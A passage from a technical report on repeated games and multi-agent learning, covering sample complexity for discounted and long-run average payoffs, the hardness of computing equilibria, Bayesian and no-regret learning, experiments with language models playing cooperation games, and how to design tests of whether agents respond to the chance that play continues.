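The same difficulty affects threats. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until it switches to permanent defection, which happens with probability p after each defection by the agent. Under the limit average, constant cooperation yields 3. Constant defection yields 5 if p = 0 but only 1 for any p above 0, which makes it a mistake. No fixed number of trials is enough for the agent to determine whether the threat exists.

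At δ = 0.99, the earlier formula for random punishments, (1 − δ)/δ, implies that the threat deters defection only if p is at least about 1%. A sample of 300 defections would reveal a threat of that size with 95% probability. If p is one in a million, the agent will probably never notice the threat, but always defecting would still score 4.9996, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing about it. Discounted payoffs are learnable from finite data because a danger too rare to appear in a reasonable sample has little effect on the score.

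An auditor can use the same reasoning. After a million risky rounds without a breakdown, the auditor can be 95% confident that p is below three in a million. The expected loss at δ = 0.99 is then at most 0.0003, and the chance of a breakdown in a deployment of 10,000 rounds is at most 3%, but the long-run average could still be 0.

Guarantees about behaviour have the same limits as guarantees about payoffs. Yang and colleagues consider requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that an agent can PAC-learn to satisfy a requirement only if a fixed number of rounds is enough to determine whether a path satisfies it. An agent can learn to maximise the probability of cooperation in the first 100 rounds, but in general it cannot learn to maximise the probability of cooperation in all rounds.

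### What makes averages learnable

Additional information about the environment can restore the guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) cites an observation by Daca and colleagues that some such information is necessary.

One option is to assume a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. If the agent knows that p is either 0 or at least one in a million, three million samples of the risky action are enough to tell which with 95% confidence. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) uses this approach for long-run averages and describes the assumption as fairly light, at least compared with knowing which transitions are possible. It may be more demanding for AI agents, because a designer would have to rule out behaviour that occurs once in a billion rounds.

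The more common option is to assume that the agent can recover from mistakes. Change the example so that a breakdown lasts 100 rounds on average, after which the risky action pays 1 again. An agent that always takes the risk then averages

1 / (1 + 100p)

which is 0.9999 when p is one in a million. This is almost exactly the discounted score from before, when breakdowns were permanent and δ was 0.99. A recovery time of 100 rounds limits the damage from a rare event in the same way as an effective horizon of 100 rounds does.

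Researchers measure how hard it is to recover in three ways:

- The *mixing time* is roughly the number of rounds after which the starting state no longer matters much, under the strategy for which this takes longest. It is about 140 in the example.
- The *span* H compares starting states. An agent that starts in a bad state collects less in total than one that starts in a good state, even if both end up with the same average. The span is the largest such difference under the best strategy. Here it is about 100, the total payoff an agent misses while it waits for a breakdown to end.
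- The *diameter* D is the expected number of rounds needed to get from one state to another by the quickest route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Here it is a million, because even an agent that wanted a breakdown would have to wait that long for one.

The span never exceeds the diameter and can be far smaller, as here. In the original example the diameter is infinite because the agent cannot recover from a breakdown. A grim partner creates the same problem, since nothing the agent does after a defection will restore cooperation. These results still apply when the partner punishes for a limited time and then forgives.

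### How many samples it takes

The sharpest rates assume a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) settles these rates up to constant factors for methods that decide in advance how often to sample each action. With S states, A actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the total number of samples needed is proportional to the formulas below. The last column applies them to the example with recovery, where S = A = 2, for an error of ε = 0.1 per round.

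| Criterion | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, δ = 0.99 | SA / ((1 − δ)ε²) | 40,000 |
| Limit average, with a known bound H on the span | SAH / ε² | 40,000 |
| Limit average, with a bound D on the diameter | SAD / ε² | 400 million |

All three formulas also contain a logarithmic factor, which is about 4.4 in the example for a failure probability of 5%. The constants in the proofs are large (over 1,300 for discounting), so the formulas are better for comparing criteria than for deciding how much data to collect. For discounting, Zurek and Chen measure error in the total payoff, which gives (1 − δ)³ in place of 1 − δ. The table converts this to error in the per-round average.

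The span-based method replaces the long-run average problem with a discounted one. If 1 − δ is about ε/H, a strategy that is nearly optimal under discounting is also nearly optimal for the long-run average. For example, ε = 0.1 and H = 100 give δ = 0.999. Substituting ε/H for 1 − δ in the discounted formula gives SAH/ε³, which was the best known rate in 2022. Later work removed a factor of 1/ε by showing that the discounted problem needs less data than in the worst case when the span is small.

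We would still need a way to bound the span. In *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) prove that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to estimate it. In their example, two strategies have almost the same long-run average. The span is 1/2 if one is slightly better and very large if the other is, so estimating the span requires finding out which strategy is better.

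An agent can find a good strategy without this estimate. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) gives an algorithm that doubles its data at each step. For a range of discount factors, it computes a strategy, a lower bound on that strategy's average and an upper bound on the average of any strategy. It stops once the two bounds are within ε of each other. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs SAH/ε² samples, without ever learning H. The owner gets a certificate at the end but cannot know at the start how long the algorithm will take, so the guarantee is weaker than PAC-learnability. It also requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

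A deployed agent usually has no simulator and can only try actions in its current state, so it may have to wait for a rare state to occur before it can learn what to do there. Tuynman and colleagues show that the number of samples needed in this setting cannot always be polynomial in the span, even if the agent knows the span. Their algorithm for this setting needs on the order of SAD²/ε² samples, or 400 trillion in the example.

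### Games

With fixed opponents, the rates for a single agent apply directly, but the number of states can be large. If a partner in the prisoner's dilemma reacts to the last k rounds, the state has to record those rounds, which gives 4^k states. At δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the formula for discounted payoffs gives 80,000 samples for k = 1, about 20 million for k = 5 and 21 billion for k = 10. These results don't cover a partner whose internal state the agent cannot work out from recent moves.

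If the task is to find an equilibrium for all the agents, most of the known rates concern games with a last round or discounting. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) considers games of T rounds with a simulator. For two agents with directly opposed interests, it finds an approximate Nash equilibrium from about

T⁴S(A₁ + A₂) / ε²

samples, where A₁ and A₂ are the agents' numbers of actions and ε is the error in the total payoff. For several agents with any interests, the same formula holds with all their action counts added up, but for a weaker concept called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a shared random device chooses everyone's strategies, and no agent gains by opting out before it learns what the device has chosen for it. Because the action counts add up and do not multiply, ten agents with ten actions each contribute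 a factor of 100, not ten billion.

Agents can also learn such an equilibrium from repeated play without central control. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) gives a bound of about SAT⁵/ε² plays of the whole game, where A is the largest number of actions any agent has.

*Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) covers discounted games between two agents with opposed interests, where a simulator is available. Yorulmaz and colleagues allow agents to have any interests and study how they learn separately, without communication or shared randomness. Their error bound for games with a last round worsens quickly as the game gets longer. In discounted games, they can cut the game off after a few effective horizons, so the number of samples grows only slightly faster than a polynomial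 as the permitted error shrinks.

Less seems to be settled for the limit average. *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (2023) studies two agents with opposed interests, so it leaves out games where cooperation is possible. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that even for single agents, sharp results exist only for fairly basic settings.

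Data also cannot confirm that a game has an exact equilibrium of a required kind. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that approximate equilibria exist for every positive ε, so a game that narrowly lacks an exact equilibrium looks almost the same as a game that has one.

### Overtaking

The definition of PAC-learnability does not apply to the overtaking criterion. As shown earlier, no formula can assign payoff streams scores that match the criterion's ranking, so "within ε of the best" has no meaning.

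Finite data cannot always settle even the easier question of which of two given strategies eventually stays ahead in expected running total. Suppose strategy X pays 1 in the first round and 1/2 on average in every later round, while Y pays 0 in the first round and 1/2 + x on average afterwards. If x = 0, X stays ahead by 1 forever. For any positive x, Y overtakes X after about 1/x rounds. When the later payoffs are randomly 0 or 1, detecting an x of 0.001 reliably takes millions of samples. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/x², so no fixed number of samples is enough for every x.

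A wrong answer here does little harm under the other two criteria. Choosing X when Y is slightly better lowers the long-run average by only x. At δ = 0.99, X is the better choice for every x up to about 0.01, and choosing Y by mistake lowers the payoff by at most 0.01.

The closest concept in research on learning is *bias optimality*. A strategy is bias-optimal if it has the highest possible long-run average and, among strategies with that average, the highest total payoff from every starting state. In finite decision problems, average overtaking selects these strategies. Zurek and Chen analyse a method that computes a bias-optimal strategy for the estimated environment, but their guarantee covers only its long-run average in the true environment. Total payoff decides between strategies only if their averages are exactly equal, which no sample can establish.

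An owner who cares about totals can instead specify a number of rounds and maximise the total payoff over those rounds. This objective is uniformly continuous, so an agent can learn it without assumptions about recovery or rare events.

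## Whether agents compute or learn their way to an equilibrium

A folk theorem shows that cooperative equilibria exist, but the agents or their designers still have to find one. A designer who knows the payoffs can try to compute the equilibrium strategies and build them into the agents. Agents from different designers may instead have to learn how the others play while the others are also learning. Either method can reach an equilibrium under conditions that depend partly on the payoff criterion, but in this report's prisoner's dilemma example, that equilibrium is often mutual defection.

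### Computing an equilibrium for two agents

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single-round game seems to be hard, even for two agents. The problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution but have no known fast method for finding it. Repetition makes the two-agent problem easier. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, give a method for the limit average whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. It follows the folk theorem:

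1. Compute each agent's minmax payoff. With two agents, this amounts to solving a game in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, which linear programming does quickly.
2. Choose feasible payoffs that give each agent at least its minmax payoff, and a cycle of outcomes that yields them.
3. Have both agents follow the cycle, and have each hold the other to its minmax payoff after a deviation.

The resulting strategies are finite machines with short descriptions. In the running game, step 1 gives each agent a minmax payoff of 1. Step 2 allows payoffs of 3 each but also 1 each, so the designer still has to choose the cooperative cycle.

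### Three or more agents

With three agents, even step 1 is hard. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that computing a minmax payoff is then NP-hard, even approximately. The proof turns a colouring problem into a punishment problem. Two punishers each name a point in a network and one of three colours. The target picks one of the punishers and guesses which point that punisher named. The target wins 1 if the guess is right, or if the punishers give one point two colours or two linked points the same colour.

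If three colours are enough to colour all n points without a clash, the punishers can hold the target to 1/n by naming random points from one such colouring. If not, the target can get at least 1/(3n²) more. Computing the minmax payoff accurately would therefore show whether three colours are enough, which is an NP-hard problem.

Equilibria need not use minmax punishments, so this alone does not make them hard to find. Borgs and colleagues prove the stronger result by adding a "kibitzer" to a single-round game. The kibitzer names one of the other agents and an alternative action for it. The named agent then pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by switching to that action, or receives the difference if switching would have made it worse off. All other payoffs are 0.

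Every agent can secure 0 in this game, and the payoffs add up to 0, so each agent gets exactly 0 in any equilibrium. If the original agents did not play an equilibrium of the original game in some round, the kibitzer could name a profitable switch and collect a positive payoff. They must therefore play such an equilibrium in every round, so finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with three agents is at least as hard as finding one of a single-round game with two.

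The result also covers approximate equilibria under discounting, where the proof uses the effective horizon of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. These rounds count for so much of the discounted payoff that the agents will probably come close to an equilibrium of the original game in at least one of them. At δ = 0.99, anyone who had the repeated-game strategies could find the single-round equilibrium by simulating about 100 rounds. The limit average doesn't bound the length of the simulation in this way, so this part of the argument doesn't directly apply to it.

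The kibitzer's game is unusual because threats have no effect in it. But Borgs and colleagues note that the problem remains hard even if each agent can also hurt all the others slightly. It is easier for some classes of games, such as those with few actions in which only the number of agents taking each action matters.

### Punishers who share a secret

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) object to this result's assumptions that deviators have unlimited computing power and that agents have no private memory between rounds. If all agents, including deviators, must run in polynomial time and can remember their earlier computations, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute an approximate equilibrium under discounting. The proof assumes that secure public-key encryption exists.

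Encryption helps because punishers can do more harm when they coordinate secretly. Suppose three agents each choose A or B, and the target gets 1 if at least one of the others chooses the same letter, and 0 otherwise. If the two punishers randomise independently, the target can always get at least 3/4 on average. If they both follow the same coin flip, which the target cannot see, it gets only 1/2 on average. Coordinated punishments are also easy to compute, because linear programming can find the best joint distribution of the punishers' actions.

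The agents use the following plan:

1. They repeat a fixed sequence of actions.
2. If one of them deviates, the others use their moves in the game to exchange encrypted messages and agree on a secret random seed.
3. From the seed they generate numbers that look random to the deviator, and they use these numbers to coordinate its punishment forever.

The punishers need no separate channel to exchange the seed. The deviator goes unpunished during the exchange, so the threat of punishment works only if the agents care enough about later rounds.

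Punishing forever may not be credible, so Halpern and colleagues also give a version with limited punishments that satisfies a computational form of subgame perfection. In this version, agents replace their encryption keys often, so that knowing any one secret key gains little. Otherwise, once an agent had published a key, switching to a program that contains the matching secret key would be profitable. Such a program exists, even though nobody has an efficient way to find it.

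Olivier Gossner had published a similar strategy in 2000 for games without discounting. Both strategies use encryption to support punishments under different payoff criteria, and their guarantees fail if a deviator can break the encryption.

### Bayesian learning

Agents can also start without an agreed plan. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to the strategies its partner might be using, updates them after each round, and plays a best reply to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that the play of such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game (recounted in Kang, 2026, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*). The agents' beliefs must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that no agent rules out anything that may actually happen. As with commitment types, a small positive probability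 is enough.

Suppose two agents play the running game with δ = 0.9, and each believes the other either plays grim or always defects. Compared with defecting, cooperating in the first round gains an agent 1.6 in discounted score if the other plays grim and loses 0.1 if the other always defects, so it is worthwhile if the agent assigns grim a probability of at least 1/17, or about 5.9%.

| Initial belief in grim | First round | Beliefs afterwards | Payoff of each |
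|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Both defect | The other always defects | 1 |
| 7% | Both cooperate | The other plays grim | 3 |

In both pairs, the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and the agents learn each other's strategies in one round and reach an exact equilibrium. One pair cooperates and the other defects because their initial beliefs differ by two percentage points.

Learners without explicit beliefs face a similar choice. Garrido-Merchán points out that noisy independent learners tend to select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, which need not be the one with the highest payoffs. When there are two strategies, as here, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either. Grim does better than constant defection against such a partner only if δ ≥ 3/5, although grim cooperation is already an equilibrium at δ = 1/2.

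Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about how agents behave, and their strategies may still differ from those of an equilibrium. Suppose two agents cooperate because each believes the other plays grim, but both would keep cooperating after a defection. Neither ever defects, so neither discovers the mistake. Their strategies are not an equilibrium, but they behave exactly as two grim agents would.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. Agents may be unable to both learn one another's strategies and reply optimally after every possible history, because one agent's optimal reply to a rich set of possible strategies may be a strategy that the other agent had ruled out.

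In 2022, Thomas Norman narrowed this contradiction to a class called *MM\* games* by requiring agents to predict and reply well only after histories that actually occur. In such a game, every agent would get less than its minmax payoff if it had to fix one action and the others chose their best reply. The earlier coin-matching game is an example, since an agent that fixes one side of the coin loses 1, while its minmax payoff is 0. The prisoner's dilemma is not, because an agent that always defects gets its minmax payoff of 1.

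### Language models that sample from their beliefs

Kang adapts this theory to large language models, which do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Kang argues that they behave more like samplers. In *posterior-sampling best response*, an agent samples one hypothesis about the others' strategies from its current beliefs and plays a best reply to it. The agents observe one another's actions, and each has a private discount factor.

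Sampling from its beliefs lowers an agent's payoff while it is unsure of its partner's strategy. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 believes there is a 90% chance that its partner plays grim and a 10% chance that it cooperates unconditionally. Constant defection would then score 1.76 on average and cooperation 3, so an exact maximiser cooperates. A sampler defects one time in ten, when it draws the hypothesis that its partner cooperates unconditionally. Kang proves that the loss from sampling, as a share of the payoff range, is at most the probability that two independent draws differ. This bound is 18% here, and would be 2% with beliefs of 99% and 1%.

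The convergence result for these agents needs several assumptions:

- The game is not an MM\* game.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies, which includes the one the others actually follow.
- As play continues, the agent's beliefs concentrate on menu entries that are equivalent to the true strategy, meaning that each of the agent's own plans would earn the same against them.
- The agent actually carries out the plan it selects.

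Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0, play almost surely reaches a round after which it stays within ε of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Unlike a PAC guarantee, the theorem gives no bound on how many rounds this takes.

The distance in Kang's theorem depends mainly on the near future. Two forecasts that agree for ten rounds and then differ completely are less than 0.001 apart. For agents who discount, a small enough distance ensures nearly equal payoffs, but two streams can be arbitrarily close and still have very different limit averages.

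The third assumption is demanding. In the example above, an agent cannot tell grim from unconditional cooperation as long as both agents cooperate, but defecting earns 1.4 against grim and 5 against unconditional cooperation. An agent that draws a new hypothesis each round will defect after ten rounds on average, and a grim partner then defects forever. The agent has now learned its partner's strategy, and the two are in equilibrium, but they no longer cooperate.

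Kang verifies the assumption for small menus that have no such look-alikes and in which a single unexpected action rules out a wrong entry. But designers cannot exclude look-alikes among the partners a deployed agent will meet.

In a simpler procedure, *social chain of thought*, the model predicts the other agents' next move and then chooses the best reply. Kang proves that if all agents do this and their predictions become accurate, they eventually play an equilibrium of the stage game. If they instead sample their predictions, their play still gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of that game, under a similar assumption about what they learn.

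In the running game, both versions defect from the first round, since defecting is the best reply to either move. The calculation does not use the discount factor, so greater patience cannot change the result. An agent can see a reason to cooperate only if it compares whole plans, including how its partner would react to a defection.

### Kang's five games

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against a copy of itself. The first version chose its action with reasoning switched off. The second used social chain of thought. The third used posterior sampling, in which the model named its partner's strategy from a list and then compared candidate strategies by simulating play.

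The games were

- the battle of the sexes, in which the agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes,
- a prisoner's dilemma,
- a game between two firms that can take turns running promotions,
- a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and
- a "lemons" game, in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy.

Each version played each game 20 times, with 200 guaranteed rounds and a continuation probability of 0.75 after that. Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

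In the first experiment, any equilibrium action counted as a success, so both mutual defection and mutual cooperation counted in the prisoner's dilemma. All three versions scored 100% in every game, except that the direct version scored 0% in the lemons game.

In the second experiment, the prompt described one cooperative plan, including its punishments, and told the agents to expect their partner to follow it. The third experiment also hid the payoffs, which the agents had to infer from noisy private observations. The table gives the share of rounds in which the agents followed the cooperative plan.

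| Game | Sampling, known payoffs | Sampling, hidden payoffs | Social chain of thought, hidden payoffs | Direct choice, hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Promotions | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Lemons | 100% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

With known payoffs, the other two versions scored 0% in all five games. Hiding the payoffs reduced the sampling version's cooperation much more than its equilibrium play. Its rate of playing any equilibrium action was still at least 90.5% in every game.

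The contrast fits the theory, since only the version that compared whole plans kept to the cooperative one. But the prompt had already specified the equilibrium and supplied favourable beliefs, so Kang describes the second experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan under such beliefs. It does not show that agents would choose cooperation on their own, and the first experiment gave them full marks for mutual defection. The software around the model also contributed by running the simulations and, when payoffs were hidden, supplying a list of possible payoff tables that included the true one.

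### Learning without regret

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee about regret and form no beliefs about other agents' strategies. An agent's *external regret* is how much higher its total payoff would have been if it had always played the best single action, given the moves the others made. Yorulmaz and colleagues explain that if every agent's external regret per round tends to zero in a repeated game, the agents' average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the stage game.

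In the running game, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Whenever an agent cooperates, defecting would have earned it 2 more against a cooperator or 1 more against a defector. Its external regret is therefore at least the number of times it has cooperated. If its regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, it has cooperated in at most 1% of them. An agent that always defects has no external regret, whatever its partner does.

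Typical algorithms guarantee a regret of order √T after T rounds. Suppose the regret is exactly √n after every number of rounds n. The criteria treat it differently:

- Under the limit average it does not matter, because the regret per round is 1/√n and tends to zero.
- Under overtaking, the best fixed action beats the learner, because the total regret grows without bound.
- Under discounting, the learner falls short by about 0.89 × √(1 − δ) per round.

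The last figure comes from the earlier formula for a discounted score as a weighted mean of averages over finite horizons. It is 0.29 at δ = 0.9, 0.089 at δ = 0.99 and 0.028 at δ = 0.999. To reduce the loss by a factor of ten, agents must be a hundred times as patient, meaning that 1 − δ is a hundred times smaller. The bounds for actual algorithms also contain a constant that depends on the payoffs and the number of actions.

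With three or more agents, no computationally efficient no-regret rule is a best reply to itself in every game. Borgs and colleagues argue that if one were, running it would be a fast way to compute an equilibrium, which their hardness result makes implausible. So in some games, an agent whose opponents all use such a rule would gain by using something else.

Learning is even harder when the state of the game changes. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove, under a standard kind of complexity assumption, that for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time method lets independent learners find accurate coarse correlated equilibria in every discounted stochastic game.

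### When exploring destroys cooperation

External regret takes the others' moves as given, although in a repeated game those moves depend on the agent's own. *Policy regret* compares the agent's payoff with what a fixed policy would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start and the others had reacted to it. Against a grim partner, the two measures rank cooperation and defection in opposite ways over 100 rounds:

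| | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Policy regret is the better measure here, but an agent may be unable to keep it low. Suppose an agent does not know whether its partner plays grim or cooperates unconditionally. The best fixed policy is constant cooperation against grim and constant defection against an unconditional cooperator. The agent can learn which partner it faces only by defecting, but one defection against grim ends cooperation for good and loses the agent 2 in almost every later round. If the agent never defects and its partner cooperates unconditionally, it gives up 2 per round.

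Whatever the agent does, even if it randomises, its long-run policy regret is therefore at least 1 per round against one of these partners. At δ = 0.9 the two possible losses are 1.6 and 2, and the best compromise still leaves a policy regret of 0.89. Discounting made rare dangers negligible for a learner, but it helps little here because the first defection triggers the punishment.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a general version for games with states. For every learning algorithm, some opponent with unlimited memory makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Limiting the opponent's memory does not guarantee slower growth, because the opponent may change how it reacts over time. Even if its reactions are stable, they may differ for every policy the learner could try, and a game with two actions, five states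 and ten steps has about 10^15 deterministic policies.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain a policy regret of order √T if the opponent has limited memory, reacts the same way throughout, and responds similarly to similar policies. A partner that punishes for a few rounds and then forgives can meet the memory condition, but a grim partner cannot, because it must remember a single defection forever.

### Learning rules that punish deviations

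Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) give a starker example in *Efficient learning equilibrium*. One possible partner repeats the agent's first move forever, and another plays the opposite move forever. In the running game, the agent's first move determines whether it can get 5 or only 1 in each later round, and nothing it learns afterwards can correct a mistake. They conclude that designers should treat learning rules as strategies and require the rules themselves to be in equilibrium.

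In an *efficient learning equilibrium*, the agents start without knowing the payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz score play by the limit average. The rules must meet two conditions for every possible payoff table, within a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of actions and the required accuracy:

- If both agents follow their rules, each averages at least what it would get in some stage-game equilibrium, minus a small ε.
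- If one agent deviates, its average is at most ε higher than if it had complied, except with a small probability.

Such rules exist whenever agents can see each other's actions and payoffs. Two agents with k actions each first try every combination, which takes k² rounds. They then compute a stage-game equilibrium, using a shared method to choose one if there are several, and play it from then on. If one agent deviates at any point, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff.

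If the punisher does not yet know all the payoffs, it assumes that every untried combination gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff and chooses its best punishment accordingly. Whenever an untried combination occurs, the punisher learns one more entry of the payoff table. The table has only k² entries, so the deviator cannot benefit from the punisher's ignorance for long.

In the running game, the agents explore for four rounds, in which agent 1 receives payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They then defect forever, because mutual defection is the only stage-game equilibrium, and this play fully meets the definition.

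Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore define a second version, the *Pareto* efficient learning equilibrium, in which the agents aim for the highest total payoff and can make side payments. In the running game, they cooperate from the fifth round on without payments. If one defects, the other defects too, which limits the defector to 1 per round. If exploiting a cooperator yielded 9 instead of 5, the highest total would be 9, so one agent would exploit the other in every round and could pay it 4.5 in compensation.

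The Pareto version provides an attainment guarantee because it specifies how agents reach the efficient payoffs and how soon. However, the owners must first adopt matching rules, and the punishment is only a Nash threat, since the punisher may lose by carrying it out.

Exploration does not reduce the agents' payoffs under the limit average, but it can under discounting. With ten actions each, the agents explore for 100 rounds, which carry 63% of the weight in the discounted payoff at δ = 0.99. Agents who discount may therefore need to be much more patient in games with more actions.

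Private payoffs cause a more serious problem. Suppose each agent sees the other's actions but only its own payoffs, in this game:

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: up | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1: down | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In the first game, the only equilibrium is up and left. In a second game, agent 1's payoffs are the same but agent 2 always prefers right, so the only equilibrium is down and right. Learning rules that work in both games must lead to each game's equilibrium. Agent 2 can then behave in the first game as if it were playing the second, which raises its payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers agent 1's from 6 to 1. Agent 1 cannot detect this, so no efficient learning equilibrium can cover both games.

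The problem disappears if the agents always receive identical payoffs, even if each sees only its own action and payoff. They can then play at random until they have almost certainly tried every combination of actions. Each agent then repeats the action it took when it first received its highest payoff.

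## Testing whether real agents respond to the future

Two agents may cooperate for a hundred rounds because each expects a defection to lower its later payoffs, because their training made them agreeable, or because the game resembles examples they have seen. Folk theorems explain cooperation only among agents that weigh later payoffs. An experimenter can check whether agents do this by changing the probability that play continues while keeping everything else the same.

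### Two thresholds

In the running game, grim cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 1/2, but grim becomes the risk-dominant, or safer, choice only at δ = 3/5, as noted earlier. Against a partner that is equally likely to play grim or to defect always, the agent's expected scores are

grim: (3 + δ) / 2

always defect: ((5 − 4δ) + 1) / 2

Between 1/2 and 3/5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but an agent needs more than even confidence in its partner to risk it. In general, grim is the better choice if the agent gives a grim partner a probability of at least

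(1 − δ) / (3δ − 1)

Human experiments provide a benchmark. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 participants played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In the repeated games, play continued after each round with a probability that the participants knew. The last two columns below show the share of people that the survey's regressions predict would cooperate in the first round of the running game.

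| δ | Average number of rounds | Confidence that grim needs | People in their first game | People in their fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | Grim is never better | 50% | 34% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 69% | 52% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 27% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% | 58% | 75% |

People barely respond to δ in their first game but respond strongly once they have experience. The regressions smooth out any jump at the thresholds. In the raw data for the fifteenth game, 17% of people cooperate where cooperation is not an equilibrium and 53% where it is.

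An experimenter can also hold δ fixed and move the thresholds by changing the payoffs. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) varied both δ and the payoffs with 266 students, who each played between 23 and 77 games with changing partners. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round, over all games.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Equilibrium from δ = | Safer choice from δ = | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 |
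|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

In the middle row, cooperation is an equilibrium at both values of δ, but it is the safer choice only at 3/4. Cooperation is more than three times as high at 3/4 as at the other value, so the equilibrium threshold alone predicts behaviour poorly. A δ above both thresholds does not ensure cooperation either. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was the safer choice, players cooperated less in the last game than in the first.

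### Designing the test

For language models, the same test could use continuation probabilities of 0, 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. The prompt has to state the probability, and a real random draw has to decide when the game ends. The first-round action is the cleanest measure, because later actions depend on what the partner did, and games with a high δ contain more of them.

If agents respond to δ as strongly as experienced people do, their cooperation rates at δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.9 will differ by about 41 percentage points, and 20 independent games at each value will usually be enough to detect the difference. If they respond as weakly as people playing their first game, detecting a difference takes about 500 games at each value.

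The test is more informative if it also includes games with a known last round and the same average length, such as four rounds for δ = 0.75. Agents that look ahead should cooperate less in these games because cooperation unravels backward from the last round.

The other is a change in the payoff of an exploited cooperator. As *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains, this payoff affects when grim is the safer choice but not when it is an equilibrium. Lowering it from 0 to −2 in the running game raises the safety threshold from 0.60 to 0.71 and leaves the equilibrium threshold at 1/2. At δ = 0.65, an agent that worries about its partner's intentions should then cooperate less, while one that only checks whether grim is an equilibrium should not.

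Messages between agents can shift the upper threshold by changing what the agents expect of each other. If a message raises an agent's confidence that its partner is playing grim from 50% to 80%, grim becomes the better choice at δ = 0.53 instead of 0.60. The prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has the running game's payoffs, a stated 70% chance of another round, and one short message per agent before each choice. Versions with a 40% and a 55% chance of another round, each with and without messages, would test both thresholds.

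### Why no finite test can observe a limit average

An experimenter can set the discount factor δ by ending games at random, but cannot set or observe a limit average, because any finite record of play is compatible with very different long-run averages.

It is just as hard to test whether an agent is *trying* to maximise its limit average. If its partner eventually forgives, the agent can do anything in the first million rounds without lowering that average, so its behaviour in those rounds cannot rule out that it is trying.

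A test can establish narrower claims, for example that agents average at least 2.9 over 500 rounds, or that their behaviour stops changing as δ rises from 0.99 to 0.999. An agent that cares only about the long run would be expected to show the second result, but so would a very patient agent that discounts and an agent that ignores δ altogether. Only testing at lower values of δ can distinguish the last agent from the other two.

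### Language models and the continuation probability

The most systematic recent evidence comes from *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The researchers called the actions A0 and A1 in the prompt and told each model to maximise its own points. Each model gave a percentage for each action, and a random draw with those percentages selected the action it played.

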